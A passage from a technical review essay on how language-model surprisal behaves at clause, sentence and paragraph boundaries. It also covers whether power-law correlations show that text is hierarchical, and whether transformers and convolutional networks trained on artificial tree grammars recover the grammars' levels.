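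The baseline terms were the token's length in characters, the previous token's surprisal, the token's relative position in the document, and flags for tokens within one, two or four positions of a boundary. The researchers split each collection of texts into ten parts, fitted the regression on nine and measured its squared error on the tenth, then repeated this until each part had been used for testing. A penalty during fitting removed waves that contributed little. The table gives the average squared errors, so lower is better.

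| Language | Baseline | Document waves | EDU waves | Sentence waves | Paragraph waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.91 | 9.92 | 9.46 | 9.55 | 9.73 |
| Spanish | 14.63 | 13.52 | 13.83 | 14.17 | 14.40 |
| German | 12.43 | 12.29 | 11.31 | 11.56 | 12.23 |
| Dutch | 9.32 | 9.60 | 8.73 | 8.92 | 9.31 |
| Basque | 9.00 | 9.17 | 8.67 | 8.85 | 9.24 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 9.62 | 9.80 | 9.07 | 9.32 | 9.55 |

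EDU-scaled waves did best in every language except Spanish, where document-scaled waves did. The cause is unclear, but surprisal just after Spanish paragraph breaks was unusually high and variable (mean 12.39, standard deviation 12.75), so a few extreme tokens may have had a large effect on the squared errors. Sentence-scaled waves beat the baseline significantly in all six languages, but paragraph-scaled waves did so only in English, Spanish and German.

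As a control, Tsipidi and colleagues shuffled the surprisals and repeated the analysis. In English, every scaling then had an error of 10.80 or 10.81. The EDU waves' advantage therefore depends on the order of the surprisals, not on having many adjustable waves. A stricter control would keep the surprisals in order and move the boundaries to random places.

EDU waves improved the fit only slightly, reducing the error by 4% to 9% depending on the language. The very low p-values reflect the consistency of the gain across the ten tests, not its size. Tsipidi and colleagues say they never expected discourse structure to determine every value. That is reasonable, because most of a token's surprisal depends on which word the writer chose, and no measure of position can predict that "ash" will follow rather than "smoke".

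It is less clear that the waves reflect a rhythm beyond the effect of the boundaries themselves. The baseline includes boundary flags to control for that effect, but each flag has a single coefficient for both sides of a boundary, so it cannot represent low surprisal before the boundary and high surprisal after it, as the waves can. In English, mean surprisal is 1.79 just before an EDU boundary and 4.67 just after, and EDUs average about 13 tokens. These figures imply that using separate means for the two positions would reduce the squared error by about 0.32 compared with a shared mean, while the EDU waves reduced it by 0.45. Token length already lets the baseline distinguish the two positions in part, since a full stop is a single character, but the jump at boundaries could still account for much of the waves' improvement over the baseline.

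The amplitudes of the individual waves are consistent with this. A smooth rise and fall over each EDU would need only the wave with k = 1, whereas a spike on the opening token needs many waves of similar amplitude. In English, the first three EDU waves had amplitudes of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.24.

### The jump at a boundary

Mean surprisal rises sharply across boundaries. In German, it goes from 1.47 on the last token of a paragraph to 7.75 on the first token of the next, from 1.07 to 7.06 across sentence boundaries, and from 1.30 to 6.39 across EDU boundaries. Tokens away from any boundary average 2.88. The pattern is the same in the other five languages.

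These averages overlap, because larger units end where smaller ones do. The number of units of each kind in the two collections makes it possible to estimate the averages for boundaries that end nothing larger:

| Boundary | English, before → after | German, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| EDU boundary inside a sentence (estimated) | 2.2 → 3.9 | 1.8 → 4.9 |
| Sentence boundary inside a paragraph (estimated) | 1.1 → 5.8 | 0.9 → 6.8 |
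| Paragraph boundary (reported) | 1.03 → 6.34 | 1.47 → 7.75 |

The first token after a boundary is harder to predict, on average, when the boundary is larger. In both languages, its surprisal rises by about 2 units from clause breaks to sentence breaks, and by 1 or less from sentence breaks to paragraph breaks. Individual tokens vary far more than this. The standard deviation after German paragraph breaks is 5.31, so the surprisal of one token is poor evidence of which kind of boundary came before it.

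In the volcano passage, a model might give "roofs" a surprisal of 2 bits and "because", which opens the next EDU, 5 bits. At the end of the paragraph, the full stop after "harbour" might have a probability of 1/2, or a surprisal of 1 bit, since the clause is complete. "However", the first word of the next paragraph, might have a probability of 1/128, or 7 bits, because that paragraph could open with the rescue, the damage or the history of the volcano. The comma after "However" is easy to predict.

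The large jump at paragraph breaks is compatible with the weak results for paragraph-scaled waves. Only about one token in 71 opens a paragraph in English, so even a large jump at those tokens hardly changes the average error.

### Why endings are easy and openings are hard

Punctuation explains much of the dip in surprisal before a boundary, but not the peak after it. The last token of a sentence is usually a full stop, which is easy to predict once the sentence is grammatically complete. The estimates for EDU boundaries inside sentences support this. Many of these boundaries have no punctuation in English, and surprisal there is only slightly below the 2.54 typical of tokens away from any boundary. In German, which puts a comma before most subordinate clauses, the dip is deeper. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) provides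 further evidence. It measured the surprisal of the language model Qwen3-4B on English stories word by word rather than token by token, and found that surprisal rose towards the end of a sentence and peaked on the first word of the next.

Tsipidi and colleagues (2025) suggest that units open with high surprisal because they often introduce new people, things, topics or discourse relations. If so, information about upcoming content should reduce surprisal most at the opening. *Is Information Density Uniform* tested this by giving the model Gemma 3 the earlier text of a story, the accompanying picture, or both. Each reduced surprisal most at the start of sentences and paragraphs, and the effect of the earlier text was the most concentrated there.

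New content is only part of the explanation. The same paper gives surprisals from another model for the caption "A polar bear is swimming". Adding the picture reduced the surprisal of "polar" from 7.87 to 0.49, but "A" stayed at about 10.4. The picture showed the animal but not how the caption would begin. This is an extreme case because the caption had no text before it, but knowing what any new sentence is about still doesn't settle how it starts. Grammar narrows the choice of the next word inside a sentence, whereas a new sentence can start with a noun phrase, a time expression, a linking word or many other things.

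Tsipidi and colleagues also suggest an explanation based on the limits of human processing. Readers do extra work at the end of a unit, when they connect its parts, so an efficient writer would put less information there and more at the start of the next unit. Reading times for the stories that He and colleagues gave to Qwen3-4B show a matching pattern. Readers slowed down on the last word of a sentence and sped up immediately afterwards, although the next word was the hardest for the model to predict. This fits the idea that readers have capacity to spare at the start of a unit, but it doesn't show that writers arrange their sentences for that reason. Punctuation is easy to predict and grammar allows many ways to start the next unit, which would produce a jump even if writers never considered their readers.

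### What surprisal leaves open about a model

Sentence openings are harder to predict, so any model that predicts text accurately will show this jump, whatever happens inside it. Even a table of how often each word follows another would give most opening words a high surprisal, because many different words follow a full stop. Such a table has no hidden states and keeps no record of the sentence beyond its last token. The jump also doesn't show that a model discards earlier text at a boundary, since earlier text helped Gemma 3 most just after a boundary. Surprisal patterns alone therefore meet none of the four tests for a distinct representation.

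He and colleagues predicted surprisal and measures of the hidden states' geometry from three properties of each word: the number of grammatical links still open, the distance spanned by the links that the word completes, and how much its meaning differs from that of the four words before it. They then added a flag for the last word of a sentence. The flag improved predictions of surprisal only slightly, but it improved predictions of the geometry much more. For example, the path of the hidden states from word to word was straightest at the last word of a sentence. They conclude that a sentence's end affects a model's internal states more than its predictions.

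The position of the flag may explain some of this contrast. The flag marks the last word of each sentence, while surprisal peaks on the word after. The size of the change in hidden state from one word to the next also peaked on the word after, and the flag added little to that measure too. The measures that gained most from the flag changed at the last word. A second flag, on the first word of each sentence, would show whether surprisal is really less sensitive to the boundary.

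The hidden-state results come closest to meeting test 3, because the geometry changed at the ends of sentences of different lengths. They do not meet test 1, because the comparison did not include punctuation, so the change could be a response to the full stop. He and colleagues examined only one kind of boundary and did not intervene on the hidden states, so tests 2 and 4 remain unresolved.

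## Does the power-law decay show that text is a hierarchy?

Text is a hierarchy if small units nest inside larger ones, as clauses do in sentences and sentences do in paragraphs. Jumps in surprisal mark where units begin, but they don't show whether the units nest. The power-law decay of correlations doesn't prove nesting either, because text without a tree structure can also produce a power law. An influential argument from physics for nesting is based on this decay, since trees can produce a power law and simple left-to-right processes cannot.

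### How a tree produces a power law

*Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (Lin and Tegmark, 2016) compares two ways of generating a sequence. In a Markov chain, each symbol depends only on the one before it. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) instead replaces one symbol with several others, chosen with probabilities that depend only on the symbol being replaced. The paper's simplest grammar starts with a single symbol and repeatedly replaces every symbol with a fixed number of new ones. If each symbol becomes two, ten rounds give 1,024 symbols, which are the leaves of a binary tree.

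Suppose every symbol is 0 or 1, and each new symbol copies the one it came from with probability 0.9. The correlation between the two is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Each further step multiplies the correlation by the same fraction, r = 0.8. In a Markov chain, two positions n apart are n steps apart, so their correlation is rⁿ. In the tree, the nearest shared ancestor of two leaves n apart is typically about log₂ n levels up. The path between them goes up log₂ n edges and down the same number, which gives

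correlation = r^(2 log₂ n) = n^(2 log₂ r)

This is a power of n. For r = 0.8 the exponent is −0.64.

| Lag n | Edges between the leaves | Correlation in the tree | Correlation in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 64 | 12 | 0.07 | 0.0000006 |
| 256 | 16 | 0.03 | less than 10⁻²⁴ |

The shared ancestor of two leaves n positions apart is sometimes much higher than log₂ n levels up, because even neighbouring leaves can sit on opposite sides of the root. In a large binary tree, averaging over all positions multiplies the correlations at lags 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on by 0.47, so the power law's exponent stays the same.

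Lin and Tegmark used mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one symbol reduces the surprisal of another. Mutual information also decays as a power law in the tree and exponentially in the chain. The exponential limit also applies to hidden Markov models, such as the word-class component of the model by Griffiths and colleagues. A Markov chain with a very long memory could imitate a slow decay, but conditioning on the previous 1,000 symbols from an alphabet of four would require more than 10⁶⁰² probabilities.

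Lin and Tegmark found that the mutual information between characters in English and French text fell roughly as a power law with distance, which rules out a Markov chain of any practical size. This doesn't establish that text has a tree structure, because they proved only that some context-free grammars produce power laws, not that every source with a power law is such a grammar. Some of the slow decay in their data also had little to do with sentences and paragraphs. Most of the long-range information seemed to come from poems in the French sample and from markup similar to HTML in the Wikipedia sample.

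### Flat segments of very uneven length

A text could be just a row of segments, each with its own topic and none nested in another. The covariance would then be proportional to the chance that two positions share a segment, as in the "lava" example. If a few segments were very long, this chance would fall with distance as a power law instead of in a straight line.

A segment of length L contains L − n pairs of positions n apart if L is greater than n, and none otherwise. Averaging this number over segments and dividing by the average length gives

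P(same segment at lag n) = [P(L > n) + P(L > n + 1) + …] / average length

If P(L > l) falls as l^(−a), the sum falls as n^(1−a). The exponent a has to be above 1, or the average length would be infinite. For example, if a is 1.5 and the shortest segment is 10 tokens, the average is 30 tokens. Two tokens then share a segment with probability 1/3 at lag 40, 1/6 at lag 160 and 1/12 at lag 640.

Flat segments with a = 1.64 give the same exponent as the tree with r = 0.8. To match the exponents measured in TinyStories and WikiText, about 0.9, flat segments would need a ≈ 1.9. Segments longer than 1,000 tokens would then be about 80 times rarer than those longer than 100.

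Altmann and colleagues derived the same relation for the gaps between uses of a single word. If the gaps are independent and the chance of a gap longer than l falls as l^(−a), with a between 1 and 2, the word's correlation with itself at distance n falls as n^(1−a). This model has no nesting, but uneven gap lengths alone account for most of the long-range correlation of "prince" in *War and Peace*.

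Real gaps do not fit this simple model exactly. *Long-Range Memory in Literary Texts* (Tanaka-Ishii and Bunde, 2016) measured the gaps between rare words, treating all words beyond a given frequency rank as one group. In classic texts from five literatures, the probability of a gap longer than l was approximately exp(−b·l^0.7). This probability eventually falls faster than any power law, so if the gaps were independent, they could not produce power-law decay at ever longer lags. The lengths of successive gaps were also correlated over long distances. Nested units could cause this correlation, but so could a series of long passages that differ in how many rare words they contain.

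One experiment seems to favour the tree. Álvarez-Lacalle, Moses and colleagues, in *A quantitative analysis of concepts and semantic structure in written language*, divided twelve books into stretches of 150 words and described each stretch by the groups of related words it contained. The correlation between stretches fell as a power law over more than 1,000 words. They then built an artificial version of a book by Kant:

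1. Divide an empty book into equal parts, each part into equal subparts, and so on down to units of about 100 words.
2. For each word in the original, choose one part at random at every level and multiply the word's chance of landing there by five.
3. Distribute the word's occurrences according to these chances.

The artificial book kept the power law, while a complete shuffle of the words destroyed it. Álvarez-Lacalle and colleagues conclude that the power law comes from the hierarchy of chapters, sections and paragraphs. But a complete shuffle destroys segments as well as nesting, so the comparison doesn't rule out flat segments as the cause.

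A sharper test would compare pairs of tokens at the same lag, with one token in each of two neighbouring paragraphs. If paragraphs nest in sections, the covariance should be higher when both paragraphs are in the same section than when a section break separates them. If the text is a flat sequence of independent segments, there should be no difference.

### Do sentences form the right kind of tree?

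Researchers can check the tree argument's assumptions against large collections of grammatically analysed sentences. In *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) used about a million sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, 3.4 million from Wikipedia and 82,000 in Japanese. They converted every tree to binary form and merged the grammatical labels into a few broad categories, such as noun phrase and verb phrase. After confirming on artificial data that their method could distinguish an exponential from a power law, they fitted both to each relationship.

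| What the argument assumes | Result for the *Wall Street Journal* |
|---|---|
| Mutual information between labels falls exponentially with the number of edges between them | A power law fits better (misfit 0.11, against 1.3 for an exponential) |
| The distance in words grows exponentially with the number of edges | It grows as the 0.72 power of the number of edges |
| The parts below two nodes are independent, given the nodes' labels | They are dependent, even for nodes far apart in the tree |

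The other two collections gave similar results.

The growth in distance matters most, because the power law depends on the tree providing short paths between distant words. In a balanced binary tree, two extra edges double the distance in words. In the *Wall Street Journal* trees, doubling the number of edges multiplies the average distance by only 1.65. English sentences tend to branch to the right, as in "wants to create a fund that would pay for repairs", where "for repairs" sits inside "pay for repairs", which sits inside "would pay for repairs". Each level adds a word or two instead of doubling the length. Converting the trees to binary form can exaggerate this lopsidedness, but distance didn't grow exponentially in the unconverted trees either.

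The mutual information between parts of speech still followed an approximate power law along the sentence, which the tree argument does not explain. Nakaishi and colleagues also built a PCFG from the frequencies of grammatical rules in the newspaper sentences and used it to generate about 13 million trees. Even in these trees, mutual information did not fall exponentially with the number of edges. Theory guarantees exponential decay only at large enough distances, and sentence-sized trees are too small for that guarantee to apply.

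Nakaishi and colleagues point out that the argument could still hold for whole texts, because a document divided into sections, paragraphs and sentences may be much better balanced than a single sentence. They consider existing collections of annotated discourse too small for the same measurements.

### Power laws without tuning

Physicists associate power-law correlations with critical points, where a system is on the edge between two kinds of behaviour, such as a magnet at the temperature where it loses its magnetism. Language models also have a temperature setting, T, which controls how random their output is. The sampling program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 get 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. Low temperatures tend to give repetitive text and high ones incoherent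 text. Some studies of GPT-2 report signs of a critical point in between, so a power law might reflect a well-chosen temperature.

In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) tested whether a tree needs such tuning. Their main artificial language had 16 tokens and a binary tree ten levels deep, so every text was 1,024 tokens long. They computed exact next-token probabilities from the tree, without training a network, and sampled 20 million texts at each temperature.

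The mutual information between the last token and earlier ones fell in steps, one for each level of shared ancestor. The averages of these steps followed a power law at every temperature tested, and the decay steepened smoothly as the temperature rose. The evidence is weakest at high temperatures, where as few as three levels were distinguishable from noise.

The formula r^(2 log₂ n) suggests why a power law doesn't require a special temperature. In a simplified version with two symbols, temperature changes r but not the number of edges, and any r between 0 and 1 gives a power law. Kühn and Rosenow offer this only as an interpretation, because temperature in the simplified version does not act like sampling temperature. They also don't rule out critical points in trained models. Their result shows that a power law alone is not evidence of a critical point, but it doesn't show that a power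 law is evidence of a tree.

*Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (2026) proposes that writing reaches a critical state without outside tuning. In finished essays, the similarity in meaning between words fell with the distance between them, approximately as a power law up to a cutoff. The range of the correlations grew from about 37 words in the shortest essays to about 71 in the longest, as it would in a critical system of limited size. But if longer essays have longer paragraphs, flat segments would also move the cutoff to longer distances.

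### Building a tree from meaning

The studies above infer a tree from correlations or take one from grammar. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, instead had a language model divide texts by meaning. Their procedure has one setting, K, the largest number of pieces allowed at each split:

1. Give the model the whole text and ask for at most K consecutive chunks, each coherent in meaning.
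2. Check that the chunks, joined together, reproduce the text exactly.
3. Give each chunk longer than one token back to the model and repeat.
4. Stop at single tokens, or when the model returns a chunk undivided.

With K = 4, the volcano passage might split into its two paragraphs and then into sentences. The second sentence might split into "Ash covered the roofs" and "because the wind blew from the north", and those into phrases and tokens. Zhong and colleagues applied the procedure to 925 Reddit stories, each about 100 to 2,500 tokens long. All the resulting trees had at least seven levels.

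They compared these trees with random ones. They split n tokens at random into K chunks by placing K − 1 dividers among the tokens, with every arrangement equally likely, and then split each chunk the same way. Adjacent dividers produce an empty chunk. For three tokens and K = 2, the first split can be 3 + 0, 2 + 1, 1 + 2 or 0 + 3, each with probability 1/4. A chunk that stays whole is not split again, but a chunk of two tokens can split in three ways, so there are eight possible trees.

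The entropy of the random trees is the average negative logarithm of a tree's probability. For long texts and K = 4, it is about 2.5 nats per token (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The language model Llama-3.3-70B had an average surprisal of 2.56 nats per token on the 925 stories. Zhong and colleagues therefore suggest that the hierarchy of meaning accounts for a major part of how unpredictable text is.

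To find the best K for each genre, they compared the chunk sizes in 50 texts with the theoretical sizes for random splitting. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. As a baseline, they also split the same texts at random and measured how far those chunks departed from the theory, because short texts never match it exactly.

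| Texts | Best K | Divergence, chunks split by meaning | Divergence, chunks split at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories written by AI (TinyStories) | 2 | 0.144 | 0.133 |
| Children's stories written by people | 3 | 0.128 | 0.181 |
| Fiction from Reddit | 4 | 0.054 | 0.031 |
| Modern poetry | 6 | 0.149 | 0.152 |

These results use splits by Llama-4-Maverick. A second model, DeepSeek-V3.1, gave the same best K for every genre. Genres with a higher best K also had higher average surprisal, from the AI-written children's stories at the low end to the poems at the high end.

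### Random splits fit almost as well

The tree cannot account for nearly all of a text's unpredictability, even though 2.5 nats is close to 2.56. It contains only chunk sizes, so replacing "ash" with "smoke" could leave it unchanged. If the text determines the tree, the entropy of the text equals the entropy of the tree plus that of the words given the tree. A tree entropy of 2.5 nats per token would leave about 0.06 nats per token for the words. An even choice between "ash" and "smoke" has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the writer could make only one such choice every 11 or 12 tokens. The trees of real texts must therefore have considerably less entropy than the random ones.

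The figure of 2.5 also depends on details of the random model that have nothing to do with language. *Information Theory of Random Composition Trees* (Sivan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examines two changes to the model. If a chunk that stayed whole gets another chance to split, the entropy for K = 4 rises to about 3.2 nats per token, according to the paper's formula. Ignoring the positions of empty chunks lowers the entropy for every K. The entropy then also peaks at K = 4, so the model would wrongly imply that poetry is more predictable than fiction.

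Random trees also lack the slow decay that prompted the search for a hierarchy. Sivan and colleagues show that for every K up to 13, the entropy of a random tree grows in proportion to length, apart from a small logarithmic correction. This entropy lacks the power-law part that Dębowski reports for real text.

The chunk sizes are no better as evidence of meaning. In fiction, random splits fit the theory better than splits by meaning, with divergences of 0.031 and 0.054, while in two of the other genres splits by meaning fit slightly better. Any text can be split repeatedly until only tokens remain, so the procedure produces a tree whether or not the text has one. The instructions also impose some of the structure. The model could cut spans of more than 200 tokens only between sentences, so the upper levels had to consist of whole sentences.

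The two kinds of split do differ in how well they recover clauses. Zhong and colleagues counted a clause as recovered if one chunk, at any level of the tree, matched it from beginning to end.

| Texts | Clauses | Recovered by splitting for meaning | Recovered by random splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 stories with clauses marked by the linguist William Labov | 1,633 | 72.75% | 1.75% |
| 100 Reddit stories with clauses marked by GPT-5.4-mini | 8,017 | 60.85% | 1.90% |

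This is strong evidence that the model's chunks follow real linguistic units. However, random splitting is a weak baseline because it rarely gets both ends of a clause right. A program that cut the text at punctuation and at words such as "because" might recover many clauses without building a tree. The result also describes the model's prompted output, not its hidden states, so it meets none of the four tests for a distinct representation.

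Clause recovery is also evidence for only one level of the hierarchy. Zhong and colleagues replaced line breaks with spaces before the model split the text, so the input did not mark where paragraphs ended. Checking whether the model's larger chunks end at the deleted breaks would extend the test to paragraphs.

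## Do networks trained on tree-structured text recover its levels?

Networks trained on text from artificial grammars recover the levels of the trees that generated it, in experiments on texts from eight to several hundred tokens long. Nobody knows the true tree of an ordinary paragraph, if it has one, so researchers can score a probe on natural text only against annotators' labels. With an artificial grammar, they write the rules, know which hidden symbol produced each token, and can often compute the best possible predictions. But these experiments only show what networks learn from data generated by a tree, and natural text may not be generated that way.

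### Grouping strings that share a parent

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, studied a grammar called the random hierarchy model. It is a PCFG with a fixed tree, and it generates a text in three steps:

1. Pick a root symbol at random from v possible symbols.
2. Replace it with s symbols from the level below, using one of its m rules, all equally likely.
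3. Do the same to every new symbol, through L levels in all. The symbols on the bottom level are the tokens, and all those above are hidden.

The rules are random, except that two different symbols can never produce the same string. This makes the grammar unambiguous, because any string of siblings has only one possible parent. In one of the paper's examples, v is 32, m is 8, s is 2 and L is 3. Each text then has eight tokens, and only 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs of symbols can be siblings at each level.

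The correlations between tokens fall in steps that follow the levels of the tree. The last token correlates most strongly with its sibling, less with the two tokens that share only its grandparent, and least with the four that share only the root. Each step divides the correlation by m, which is 8 in this example.

A learner can use these correlations to find the hidden symbols. If the tokens are numbered from 1 to 8, tokens 5 and 6 are linked to token 8 only through their own parent, so all pairs with the same parent give token 8 the same probabilities. The learner can count how often each token appears in position 8 after each pair in positions 5 and 6, then group the pairs with matching counts. Given enough data, the 256 pairs fall into 32 groups of eight, one for each hidden symbol. The learner can then treat the groups as symbols and repeat the procedure one level up. Similarly, in English,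 "it" and "the volcano" can both come before "erupted", which suggests that they are the same kind of unit.

### More data reveals higher levels

Counts from a small sample are noisy. With P training texts, the noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√(v²P), and a level becomes detectable only when its correlation exceeds this. Setting the two equal gives the number of texts needed for level ℓ, counting upwards from the tokens:

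P_ℓ = v m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

Each level therefore needs m² times as much data as the one below it, or 64 times as much in the example. The paper's formulas give these values:

| Preceding tokens used | Training texts needed | Average number of possible last tokens | Upper bound on average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 32 | 5.0 bits |
| 1 | about 340 | 8.7 | 3.1 bits |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 3.1 | 1.6 bits |
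| 7 | about 1.4 million | 1.7 | 0.8 bits |

A learner that memorised whole texts would have to memorise 67 million different ones. A fourth level would raise that number to about 10¹⁵, while grouping would need only about 90 million texts.

Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers to predict the last token. With more training data, the loss (the average surprisal on new texts) fell in steps, at roughly the predicted training-set sizes. Transformers given only part of the context matched the first steps and then stopped improving. The steps therefore came from using more distant tokens, not from better use of the nearest ones.

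Cagnetta and Wyart tested what a convolutional network, which combines small patches of neighbouring positions at each layer, represented internally. They either redrew the tokens below a hidden symbol while keeping the symbol itself, or replaced the symbol. Once the training set passed the threshold for a level, redrawing the tokens no longer changed the states in higher layers, but replacing the symbol still did.

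This network had an advantage because its patches matched the branches of the tree, which gave every hidden symbol a natural place in the network. Cagnetta, Favero and Sclocchi (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, found that convolutional networks improve faster with data than transformers on this kind of grammar, for the same reason. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that deep convolutional networks can learn the grammar level by level from texts labelled with their root symbols. Cagnetta and Wyart had no such proof for their task, which was to predict the last token.

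### Short-range levels come first

A transformer has no tree structure built in, since any token can attend to any other. *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it learns a tree's levels anyway. The grammar had four symbols and a binary tree four levels deep, so each text had 16 tokens. Its rules were unambiguous but had unequal probabilities.

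They also built a filter that removes correlations above a chosen level. Given the root, the filter draws each symbol on that level independently, with the same individual probabilities as in the full grammar, then generates everything below as usual. Depending on the level, this leaves correlated blocks of eight, four or two tokens, or single tokens linked only through the root.

For each version of the grammar, an algorithm called belief propagation, which Kühn and Rosenow also used, gives the exact probabilities of a missing token. It works as follows:

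1. For each pair of tokens, compute the pair's probability under every possible parent. Where a token is missing, add up the probabilities of all the tokens that could fill the gap.
2. Use the results to do the same for the pairs of parents, and continue up to the root.
3. Work back down the tree, combining at each symbol the evidence from the rest of the text, until reaching the missing token.

Running the filtered version of this algorithm on unfiltered text shows how well a reader could predict knowing only the lower levels. Garnier-Brun and colleagues compared these predictions with those of four-layer transformers trained to fill in one missing token per text. Early in training, the transformers' predictions were closest to those of the most heavily filtered version. They then came closest to versions with larger and larger blocks, and ended close to the exact probabilities for the full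 grammar. The match also held, with more scatter, on random strings very unlike the training texts.

Another experiment makes it less likely that the transformers had found a different method with similar results. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained transformers to identify the root of filtered texts, then tested them on unfiltered texts. The transformers were as accurate as belief propagation with the same filter, which also wrongly treats the test texts as filtered.

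The levels also appeared in order across the layers. In the first layer, tokens attended mainly to close neighbours, and in later layers to larger blocks. Probes on a token's hidden state identified its parent from the first layer onwards, its grandparent from the second, and so on. At each layer, they identified ancestors higher than these less accurately. The probes were small networks that could have computed part of the answer themselves, but the same type of probe was less accurate on earlier layers, so the later layers must have added information.

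Layers match levels one to one partly because the experiment used transformers with exactly as many layers as the tree had levels. Garnier-Brun and colleagues prove that four layers are enough for belief propagation, even though going up and down this tree takes eight steps. They do not claim that trained transformers use the construction in their proof.

### Does learning always go from small units to large ones?

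In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) trained small transformers on recursive grammars, in which a symbol can contain another copy of itself. They measured the loss separately for each subgrammar, the part of a grammar that produces one kind of unit, and found that the transformers improved on all subgrammars in parallel. They attribute the contrast with Cagnetta and Wyart's stages to that study's grammar, which has no recursion, and its networks, which predict only the last token.

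The second difference can't be the whole explanation, because Garnier-Brun and colleagues hid tokens at random positions and still found stages. The two results may also be compatible. In two of the grammars that Schulz and colleagues plot, the main subgrammars follow one another or are alternatives, and none contains another. A transformer could learn three such subgrammars at the same rate while learning the short-range links within each one first.

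### Units of varying length

In a fixed tree, position alone determines which tokens belong together. Tokens 5 to 8, for example, always form one unit, so a network doesn't need to infer where each unit starts. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) removed this shortcut by letting each symbol produce either two or three others. The same string can then have several local readings, just as "the complex houses" in English can be a noun phrase or a noun phrase followed by a verb.

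Parley and colleagues show how correlations with the root can resolve such ambiguities, and predict that the data needed will grow as a power of the number of rules and the size of the vocabulary. The amount of data that convolutional networks and transformers needed to learn to identify the root fitted this prediction. The researchers argue that a network could not learn the task from so little data without reconstructing the tree. This is indirect evidence that networks recover the levels, because the argument depends on ruling out every other efficient strategy.

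Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, looked for the levels directly. Their grammars also have rules of two or three symbols and produce texts of up to 729 tokens. The hardest grammars have only three symbols at each level, which makes short stretches of text highly ambiguous. They trained models the size of GPT-2 small to predict the next token, then used linear probes to identify every token's ancestors. The probes combined hidden states from the whole text, because a unit's type is rarely clear from its start. The table gives percentage accuracies for the hardest grammar. GPT-2 here is a variant with a newer way of encoding position, and DeBERTa is a model trained to fill in missing tokens.

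| Levels above the tokens | GPT-2, trained | DeBERTa, trained | GPT-2, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| 2 | 97.7 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| 3 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| 4 | 93.3 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| 5 | 94.2 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

DeBERTa did worse on the highest levels. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model can usually fill in a missing token from the 20 or so tokens around it, so it has little need for units that span hundreds. Garnier-Brun and colleagues' transformers succeeded on a similar task, which fits this explanation because their texts had only 16 tokens.

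Allen-Zhu and Li could identify a unit from the hidden states at its last token and the positions immediately next to it. After they subtracted the average effect of distance on attention, tokens at the ends of units attended most to the nearest ends of other units. They compare this to dynamic programming, a parsing method that stores a result for each completed stretch of text and combines neighbouring stretches into longer ones.

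This attention pattern is one way to collect the information, but a network can represent the units without it. One variant of GPT-2 had fixed attention that averaged earlier tokens over windows of various lengths, so it could not single out boundaries. Probes on this variant still identified 93.5% of ancestors at the highest level in the table.

Allen-Zhu and Li's results meet tests 1 and 3 for their artificial language, because the probes far outperformed probes on an untrained network and tracked boundaries between units of varying length. The results partly meet test 2, since the probes recovered different labels at each level, but they don't meet test 4, because nobody altered the hidden states.

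### Topics without a tree

Networks can also learn groups of related words from text with no levels. Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, generated documents from a topic model with ten topics of ten words each. Every document mixed a few topics, and word order carried no information. They trained a one-layer transformer to fill in missing words, then looked for the topics in its embeddings (the vectors that represent each word before any attention) and in its attention component.

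Li and colleagues found that either embeddings or attention alone could capture which words share a topic. When they fixed the attention so that every word drew equally on all the others, words from the same topic acquired similar embeddings. When they fixed the embeddings instead, the attention component learned to use each word mainly as evidence for others on its topic. During this training, the weights that determine what a word contributes grew first, and those that determine how much attention it receives grew later. Stages in training are therefore not enough to show that a network is learning the levels of a tree in order.

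Li and colleagues found similar effects in models trained on natural text. They fitted 100 topics to Wikipedia and kept only words closely tied to one topic. In BERT, attention between words on the same topic was 1.32 times as strong as between words on different topics. The ratio was 2.14 in another model, ELECTRA, and 1.00 in an untrained BERT.

A model that links "lava" with "ash" in this way could detect the change of subject in the volcano passage without representing either paragraph as a unit. Cagnetta and Wyart cite experiments in which the training data fitted both a tree and a simpler, non-hierarchical source, and neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the tree.

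### How far back a model can learn to look

The argument about noisy counts applies to any text where correlations weaken with distance, whether or not it has a tree structure, because a limited training set hides the weakest correlations. In the earlier example, two positions in the same paragraph both hold "lava" with probability 20 in a million, compared with one in a million if the positions were independent. A learner with a million tokens would find about 20 such pairs at a short lag, where chance predicts one. With ten thousand tokens, it would usually find none and could not tell that the two positions were related.

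Cagnetta and colleagues turn this into a formula for natural text. The strongest correlation at lag n falls as n^(−β), and the noise in correlations measured from P tokens falls as P^(−1/2). The longest usable lag, or horizon, is where the two are equal:

n^(−β) ∝ P^(−1/2), so n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

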